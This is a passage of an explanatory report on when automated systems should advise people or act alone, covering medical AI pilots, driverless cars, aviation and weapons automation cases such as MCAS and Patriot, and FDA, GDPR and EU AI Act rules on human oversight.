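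If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with this accuracy sends about 171 people to a specialist and clears 829, 13 of whom have it. The system decides alone only on those 829, because the specialist examines everyone else. Despite the 13 missed cases, it can still find more cases than specialists would, because many people with diabetes don't have their eyes checked as often as they should. If only 60% would visit a specialist, even one who never made a mistake would find about 60 of the 100 cases, while the system would find 87 by testing everyone at a routine appointment. The disease also tends to develop slowly, so next year's test can catch many of the cases the system missed.

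Some chest X-ray software follows the same principle. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European certification for a program that writes the report itself when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves all other images to a radiologist. This is harder to do safely than the eye test, because a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions and the program must rule out all of them. In a hospital where most patients are ill, the program may also clear too few images to save much work.

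### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. State and federal law would not normally allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system covers about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

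Doctronic's prescription renewal system in Utah has so far had an advisory role, although news reports often describe it as autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor has to authorise every renewal. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that this phase covers 250 patients. Accounts of the later phases differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says that physicians will review all decisions for the next 1,000 patients after they are made, and then 5% to 10% of decisions each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that the review will already be limited to a 10% sample in the second phase.

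In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. These percentages correspond to the following numbers for 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, first physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, neither physician approved | 22 |
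| System passed the case on, physician agreed with its caution | 193 |
| System passed the case on, physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

Without prior review, patients in all of the first three groups would have received the drugs before any physician looked at their case. The 22 are not necessarily errors, since the physicians may only have wanted a recent laboratory result. The 655 may include errors, because the reviewing physicians work with Doctronic and judged the information that its system gathered, so they could easily miss a side effect that the system never asked about.

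The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing their drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. On this view, a renewal appointment is valuable mainly for what the doctor notices beyond the prescription, which the agreement rates don't measure. Doctronic replies that many patients stop taking their drugs because renewing them is too difficult. Both could be right about different patients, so the pilot would have to compare the health of people who use the system with that of similar people who don't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says in its three-month update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses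 that someone could exploit.

Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It has also approved a pilot that ends prior review sooner. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight acne creams and gels to patients in the state, including patients with no earlier prescription. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. The system sends prescriptions for the next 400 patients itself, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The system therefore changes from adviser to substitute at the 101st patient. Writing a new prescription is a bigger decision than renewing one, but the likely harm is dry or peeling skin, and the patient can stop using the product.

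### Taxis that drive only where they can

A driverless car can't rely on a passenger who isn't watching the road to take over in a difficult situation, so the company has to decide in advance which trips the car can take. It limits the car to mapped areas and conditions the car can handle, and doesn't send one for trips outside those limits. This way, nobody in the car has to notice the software's mistakes, as a driver must with a supervised steering system. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, operates cars without human drivers within such limits.

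The latest independent comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The difference varied by city:

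| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, with few miles driven |

The researchers had to make many judgements to compare the crash rates, because companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars, while about half of all crashes between ordinary drivers go unreported. They read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, compared with about 200 expected for human drivers. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower than human drivers'.

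Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as reporting 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because the cars and the mix of cities have changed since 2024. No outside group has yet published a check of the newer figures. Neither comparison covers snowy mountain roads, where Waymo doesn't send its cars. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

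### When the confidence score drifts

Dividing cases between a system and people works only if the system's confidence means the same thing in use as in testing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 old mammograms, the software found more cancers than the first radiologist had. The researchers then ran it on new images at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care. Its scores had shifted, so they had to reset the threshold.

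Suppose a new scanner in the invented screening programme makes images look slightly smoother, so the AI system rates 75,000 of them as clearly normal instead of 60,000. If the additional 15,000 women have cancer at a rate of 2 per 1,000, the number of women with cancer whose images no radiologist reads rises from 12 to 42. The hospital may not learn of these cancers for a year or two, but it could see within days that the share of images rated clearly normal had jumped from 60% to 75%. It should therefore monitor that share and return the cases to radiologists when the share changes. This check fails if the share stays the same but different women's images are rated clearly normal.

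Updates to the software can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule that gives two readings to every image with a score of 10 therefore selects different women after the update. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so with either version more than half of the cancers that radiologists had missed would have gone to a single reader.

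Companies also have reasons to widen the class of cases after approval. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warns of this "scope creep". She argues that once people have accepted a system, its makers may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it received at the start.

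### The cases that remain

If the software takes the easy cases, the cases left for people are harder on average. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 67 seconds on an image without a normal tag and 39 seconds on an image with one. Removing the tagged images from the software group would have cut the number of readings by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%. A hospital that reduced its staff in proportion to the number of cases would leave the remaining radiologists too little time for each image.

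The radiologists' accuracy will also look worse, even if they work as well as before, because they no longer see the images that almost anyone would get right. But cancer becomes less rare among the images they do see, rising from 6 per 1,000 to about 15 in the invented programme. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear, so this may help them. A trial would need to test whether this gain outweighs the loss of easy cases, which also gave the radiologists some rest and showed trainees what normal looks like.

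Once nobody reads the easy cases, the hospital also stops learning how a person would have decided them. The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample. But a 10% sample of the clearly normal images is 6,000 images, in which a radiologist would find fewer than one cancer on average. If the program began to miss twice as many cancers, the sample would probably contain one or two, too few to cause alarm. Random checks can quickly reveal a common error, but they are nearly useless for rare ones. Utah's pilot also relies on complaints. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report harm from a renewal if it becomes aware of it, so a patient who falls ill and never contacts the company may not appear in the reports.

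### How many cases without a miss?

Proving that a system rarely makes a mistake takes many cases. If it misses a share *p* of cases, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *n* cases without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

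To show that a system misses fewer than 1 case in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a single miss. With one miss, it needs about 47,000 cases, and with two, about 63,000. The system must have decided each of these cases alone, and the hospital has to know the true answer, which for breast cancer can mean waiting two years.

A small pilot cannot rule out rare harms. If all 250 patients in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot avoided serious harm, that would rule out only a serious harm rate above 1.2%. For Nolla's first 500 acne patients, the figure would be 0.6%. That may be enough for a skin cream, but it is far too weak for a drug that can stop the heart. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 250 to 300 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer people per mile. Waymo's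 220 million miles would not be enough even with no deaths. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparisons that include them need fewer miles.

The target of 1 in 10,000 is also a choice, and it may be stricter than the standard for people. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in 1 of about 7,700 images that the software had tagged as normal, so the software would have missed the target. In the control group of MASAI, where two radiologists read every image, about 1 woman in 570 had an interval cancer. That group includes women with difficult images, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they show that judging the software against perfection can be misleading. A fairer test would compare what the software and the radiologists miss among the same easy cases.

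Evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. The company behind PRAIM's software updated its AI models three times in about 20 months, so each version was used for about five months on average. Strictly, the count of cases without a miss restarts with each version, although a company can test a new version on old images with known outcomes.

The compressor plant has an even harder problem, because at three shifts a day it would need 27 years to record 30,000 shifts. It could combine its records with those of other plants that use the same detector, but their compressors may run at different speeds or carry different loads, and the detector's confidence may not mean the same thing there.

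## When is automatic action justified as a last resort?

The plant can't wait 27 years for proof that its detector is reliable enough to decide alone. But it may not need that proof to let the detector stop the compressor in an emergency, when a bearing seems about to break up and the operator hasn't answered the alarm, because the alternative may be that nobody acts.

### When does acting beat warning?

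Suppose a system has raised an alarm and can either warn a person or act by itself. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the alarm is true
- *r*, the chance that a warned person acts in time
- *H*, the harm that acting on a true alarm averts
- *C*, the harm that a needless intervention does

If the system only warns, harm follows when the alarm is true and the person doesn't act in time, so the expected harm is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. If the system acts, harm follows only when the alarm is false, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. Automatic action is therefore better when

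*p*(1 − *r*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *H* = 100 and *C* = 5, if a warned person has a 10% chance of acting in time, the left side is 27 and the right side is 3.5, so the system should act. If the person has a 95% chance, the left side falls to 1.5 and a warning is better. The better choice changes even though the detector is equally unreliable in both cases.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest predictive value that justifies automatic action, which is *C* / (*C* + (1 − *r*)*H*). With *H* still at 100:

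| Chance that a warned person acts in time | Needless action costs 5 | Needless action costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 36% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 91% |

Automatic action can be justified even when the detector is mediocre. If needless interventions do little harm and people rarely respond in time, the system should act even when 17 of every 18 alarms are false. It only has to do better than the person would in the seconds that remain, when the person may be able to do very little.

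The inequality assumes that automatic action always works on a true alarm. If it works on only a share *s* of true alarms, (1 − *r*) becomes (*s* − *r*), and a system that succeeds less often than the warned person should never take over. The inequality also assumes that false warnings are harmless. But people sometimes act on them, so warnings cause some needless interventions too, which strengthens the case for automatic action. Finally, it assumes that each alarm is a single event, that *H* and *C* are on the same scale, and that *p* is measured where the system is used. Several of the failures below happened because one of these last three assumptions did not hold.

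*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general method. It compares a person's misses and false alarms with those of an automatic system, weighted by their consequences and by how often failures occur. The paper also discusses criteria other than expected value, which a designer might prefer if one rare outcome would be intolerable.

### Braking for a driver who hasn't braked

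Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to measure how fast a car is closing on whatever is ahead. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't. In most cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out the probabilities for a driver who fails to react when the car ahead slows sharply. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer detects the danger, notices that the driver isn't braking, and gets the driver to respond. Automatic braking needs only the first two. In an invented example where the computer succeeds at those two steps 95% and 98% of the time, and 60% of drivers respond to the warning in time, a warning prevents 56% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 93%. Both designs make false interventions equally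 often, but a false warning is annoying, while needless hard braking may cause a rear-end collision.

Automatic braking can also wait longer than a warning can. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and can stop in about 12 metres under hard braking, so the software can wait to decide until a stationary obstacle is 0.9 seconds away. A driver who needs a second and a half to react must get the warning 33 metres from the obstacle, or 2.4 seconds away. Between those two points, many apparent dangers disappear because the driver brakes or the car ahead turns off. With the same sensors, *p* can therefore be higher when the software brakes than when it warns. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that delaying a warning to gather more evidence leaves the driver less time to respond.

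However, a driver who hasn't braked may be looking at a phone or may see that the road is clear. The system can't tell which from the brake pedal alone, but it might with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

Crash records broadly support the model. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither warnings nor automatic braking, and cars that had both did so 50% less often. On these figures, automatic braking prevents about a third of the crashes that remain when a car only warns. Cars with both functions were also hit from behind 20% more often. Inagaki and Sheridan had expected this drawback, although some of the braking that led to these crashes may have been necessary. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the cars had systems from different makers.

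### Pulling up for a pilot who can't

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Older F-16s had a system that warned the pilot to pull up, but no warning could help an unconscious pilot. In an account on Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, a former F-16 pilot says the warnings usually came late or at very low altitude and were sometimes false.

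The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. According to *Auto GCAS*, published by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

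Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16. His instructor could see that the aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground, and then it automatically rolled upright and climbed. In the inequality, *r* was zero and *H* was the student's life. *C* would also have been small, because a conscious fighter pilot can usually tolerate an unexpected pull-up of that force.

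The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in F-16s that hit the ground that November and December. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. It also states that three quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate by the laboratory, which developed the system, and not a measured fall in deaths. The count of saves is firmer evidence, though some of the conscious pilots might have recovered without help.

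The inequality would justify a great many needless pull-ups to save an unconscious pilot's life. Yet the system's designers gave avoiding them a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The reason must be the later effects of false activations, which the inequality leaves out. F-16s often fly low on purpose, so even a small rate of false activations would interrupt many normal flights. Pilots who repeatedly had to fight the system would want it switched off, and it could not save anyone while it was off. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how testers adjusted the predicted flight paths, the recoveries and the altitude margins to both widen the protection and reduce needless activations.

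### Landing for a pilot who is still awake

If the only pilot of a small aircraft has a heart attack, there may be nobody else on board who can land it. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, is designed for such emergencies. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), anyone on board can start it with a guarded button. It picks a suitable airport, flies there while broadcasting automated messages, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

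Emergency Autoland can also start by itself. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the American aviation regulator, describes two situations in which this happens, after the system has stabilised an aircraft that was flying erratically and after it has descended because cabin pressure fell. In both, the system checks whether the pilot responds and takes over only if nobody does, which makes it a form of action unless vetoed. A pilot can also cancel it later with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*.

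Its first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. But both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. Aviation International News reports that they let the system finish because of cloud, mountains and ice.

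This undermined an assumption behind the system's approval. Autopilots that land airliners in fog need double or triple redundancy, and the general target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard by arguing that a flight with no working pilot is probably lost anyway. Neither Garmin nor the FAA told The Air Current which requirements they had relaxed.

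Suppose, for illustration, that the system crashes in one landing out of 100. If the pilot is unconscious and the passengers can't fly, using it replaces near-certain death with a 1% risk of a crash. If a working crew would crash once in 1,000 landings in the same conditions, letting the system continue makes a crash ten times as likely, unless the crew would catch its mistakes. Those mistakes would have been hard to catch, because the flight manual supplement describes only in general terms how the system works and does not mention that it can't abandon a landing and try again. The pilots also found that they couldn't change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland.

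The King Air pilots may still have chosen well. They may have judged that sudden decompression had impaired them, and although the manual limits the system to cases of incapacitation, pilots may break rules in an emergency. But regulators accepted the system's level of reliability for hopeless cases, and if more healthy pilots use the system, it will also be used in cases that aren't hopeless. Something similar has happened with the whole-aircraft parachute on Cirrus planes. Its maker credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002, and The Air Current notes that pilots have sometimes used it when they could conceivably have landed.

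Real-world use so far provides little evidence of how reliable Garmin's system is. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that, despite the number of aircraft carrying it, the system had only one recorded real-world activation as of October 2026. One success rules out only a failure rate above 95%, with 95% confidence. The main evidence comes from Garmin's test flights, which began in 2014. But for an aircraft with nobody left to fly it, even a fairly unreliable system would be far better than none.

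### A warning system for mid-air collisions

Airliners have an advisory system for an equally deadly danger, midair collision. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects other aircraft through their transponders, the devices that report their position to radar. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, typically with less than half a minute to spare.

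This design is reasonable under the inequality. Two trained and alert pilots have time to follow a simple instruction, so *r* should be high. A needless sharp climb could injure passengers or bring the plane close to a third aircraft, so *C* is larger than in a fighter.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The Russian crew followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

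The Russian crew had about half a minute to follow the instruction to climb, which was enough time. The warning failed because a person with authority was telling them to descend, and the rules at the time didn't say clearly enough which instruction took priority. A high *r* measured in simulators, where nobody contradicts the system, would not have predicted this. The disaster also shows that coordinated advice is only safe if both crews follow it. The cargo crew followed their system's instruction and descended into the other aircraft's path.

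One possible remedy was to raise *r*, and international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Another was to automate the manoeuvre, and some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the TCAS instruction on autopilot while the pilots watch. The rule is much cheaper, but it relies on a frightened crew remembering it.

### One broken sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how automatic action can go wrong even when the action looks modest. Its MCAS software (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down if it seemed to be pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, which can make the wings lose lift. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

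Pilots could reverse each nose-down push with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

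False activations were very rare across all flights, but once the sensor had failed, every activation on that flight was false, so *p* can't be treated as the same for every activation. The harm also grew with each repetition. One mistaken push would have been a nuisance the pilots could correct, but twenty in a row left them struggling to keep the aircraft in the air. Any estimate of *C* therefore has to include the harm from everything the system might do until someone stops it.

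MCAS also made no use of what the pilots were doing. An automatic brake does not intervene when the driver is already braking. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up, which was good evidence that the sensor was wrong, but the software kept acting on the sensor's reading.

The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew had to work out from a confusing mix of warnings that these switches would help. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's backup handwheel, so they switched the motor on again. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down farther than the pilots can correct by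 pulling on the controls.

### The Patriot missile's two kinds of alarm

The American Patriot system tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a psychologist who had worked on it since the late 1970s (Center for a New American Security, 2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

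The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of those engagements certainly succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The two shootings amount to a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties, far lower than most detectors in this report would achieve.

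On these totals, automatic fire looks justified. Nine of eleven engagements (82%) were correct. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that letting a missile through could cause thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would cause fewer than ten. With *p* at 0.82 and *H* only 20 times *C*, the inequality favours automatic fire unless a warned crew would respond in time in about 99% of cases.

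But the totals combine two kinds of alarm. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot classified one of the friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. All nine enemy missiles the Board lists were ballistic. Ballistic-missile alarms were therefore true nine times out of ten, while the only recorded anti-radiation alarm that led to a launch was false, so battery crews needed a different rule for each kind of alarm.

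That second kind of alarm led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the aircraft began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent out an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of query.

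The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, after about a minute to decide. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had no direct link to headquarters that could have shown them the wider situation. Their decision therefore rested almost entirely on the computer's classification, and their consent added little protection. Waiting would have helped, because the Tornado's path was about to change and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But Patriot doctrine was to engage early, whereas Auto GCAS acts only at the last instant.

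An Army briefing later in 2003 recommended running the systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, but accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. If 50 missiles arrive at once, a crew can't examine each one, so *r* falls, and most of the alarms are true. Over Kuwait, by contrast, there were a great many friendly aircraft and very few missiles.

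### How far can one condition make up for another?

These cases suggest that automatic action is safest when the person has too little time to respond, harm is nearly certain without it, the action is narrow and mild, the sensors are independent, needless activations are rare and the override works. None of the successful systems fully meets all of these conditions, but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another.

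The time available to respond is sometimes a poor stand-in for *r*, how often warned people do the right thing. The crews at Überlingen and in Kuwait had between half a minute and a minute, and still made the wrong decision. Even ten minutes would not help an unconscious F-16 pilot. A designer should measure *r* directly under realistic pressure, including contradictory instructions and other work.

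A mild automatic action can be justified when harm is only likely, but a drastic one is justified only if harm is otherwise nearly certain. Automatic braking often starts before a crash is certain, and it is still worthwhile because a needless stop usually does little damage. Autoland takes over the whole flight, so only the near-certainty of a crash justifies it, and that justification no longer applies when conscious pilots use it. MCAS had neither justification, since a normal flight was in no danger and repeated nose-down commands close to the ground were deadly.

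Independent sensing is worth most when the action can do great harm. If two sensors each give a false reading on one flight in 10,000, both will do so on only one flight in 100 million, provided that nothing affects them both. Ice that freezes both would remove most of the benefit. In the Tornado case, Patriot's computer counted the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of an enemy, but a broken transponder doesn't reply either. Autoland's lower redundancy is more tolerable because it acts when the flight would otherwise be lost.

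An override is useless to an unconscious pilot and can be dangerous if the wrong person uses it. Garmin designed Autoland's touchscreen partly to keep frightened passengers away from the disconnect button. For cars, Inagaki and Sheridan describe a system that stiffens the steering wheel when another car is approaching in the next lane, but still lets the driver change lanes by pushing harder. This prevents fewer crashes than blocking the wheel, but it does less harm when the computer is wrong. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but not a system that blocked their lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

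At the compressor plant in the earlier example, about 16% of the detector's alarms are true, a wreck loses 20 days of production, and a needless stop loses one. If an operator beside the machine would respond in time to 95% of true alarms, the expected loss per alarm is 0.16 days with a warning and 0.84 days with an automatic stop. If the operator is at the other end of the plant and would respond in time to only 10%, the expected loss with a warning rises to 2.8 days, and the automatic stop is much better. The two options are equal when the operator would respond in time to about 73% of true alarms.

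The plant could therefore give the operator a countdown to the shutdown that lasts as long as a failing bearing can safely run. Any response from the operator could pause it, even pressing a button that means "I'm on my way". If the operator presses the button and then gets held up by the leak, the countdown should start again.

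## What do regulators and armed forces require before a system may act alone?

A plant can largely choose how long its own countdown lasts, but hospitals, banks and armies have to follow outside rules. Many of these rules are stricter for a system that acts alone than for one that advises a person. The line between the two depends on what the manufacturer intends in American medical law, on how strongly the output influences the decision in European data protection law, and on who selects the target in the Pentagon's weapons policy.

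### Medical software that only "supports" a doctor

American law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and the maker of a device may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress created an exception in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on that exception, lists four conditions, and a program has to meet all of them:

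1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and isn't meant to replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

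An advisory role is therefore not enough to exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Mammography software is a device even when a radiologist makes every decision, because it analyses images. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. The law does allow a device to act alone. The eye-screening system that clears patients without a clinician is a device, and its approval was based on a trial of its accuracy when working alone.

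The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version three weeks old. The main change from earlier policy concerns software that recommends a single option. The FDA still reads the third condition as requiring a choice of options, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA can also withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

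Small changes can turn an unregulated program into a regulated one, as these examples from the guidance show:

| The FDA doesn't enforce the device rules | The FDA does enforce them |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
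| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for back pain after an injury |

The doctor makes the decision in every cell of the table; only the kind of data or the time available differs. The FDA set the time limit because people over-rely on software more when they can't stop to consider other information. MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably fail this condition, because meningitis needs urgent treatment.

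The preference for several options has less support. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw one recommendation made better decisions than those who saw a list. The fourth condition is also weaker than it sounds, since showing students more of an aid's reasoning didn't help them reject its wrong advice. A program could meet all four conditions and doctors could still follow most of its wrong advice.

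This is possible because the law depends on the software's intended use. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it sets no minimum for how many errors doctors must catch. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their products as advisory. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's note to investors and product leaders, recommends using ordinary clinical information, offering options rather than commands and explaining the software's reasoning. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, concludes that the guidance gives sophisticated software more room to operate without oversight if its makers frame it as "support".

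The incentive does some good, because software mistakes are easier to catch when a company explains its software and keeps it out of emergencies. But the earlier policy also gave companies a reason to add a poor second option so that their output would count as a list. The new, more lenient policy should weaken that reason.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

European data protection law comes closer to testing how much a system actually influences a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

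A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

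The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank counted as having made a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the bank how the score was calculated, and the bank didn't know. SCHUFA knew, but could have said that it hadn't made a decision.

It can be hard to show that someone draws strongly on a score. Suppose a score marks 1,000 applicants as poor risks, and clerks who see it refuse 950 of them. If the clerks would have refused 900 of the same people without the score, the score changed few outcomes. If they would have refused only 300, it accounts for at least 650 refusals. The clerks agree with the score 95% of the time in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the score was redundant or decisive. The regulator would also need to know what the clerks would have decided without it.

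### The right to a stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a system that decides in place of a person can comply.

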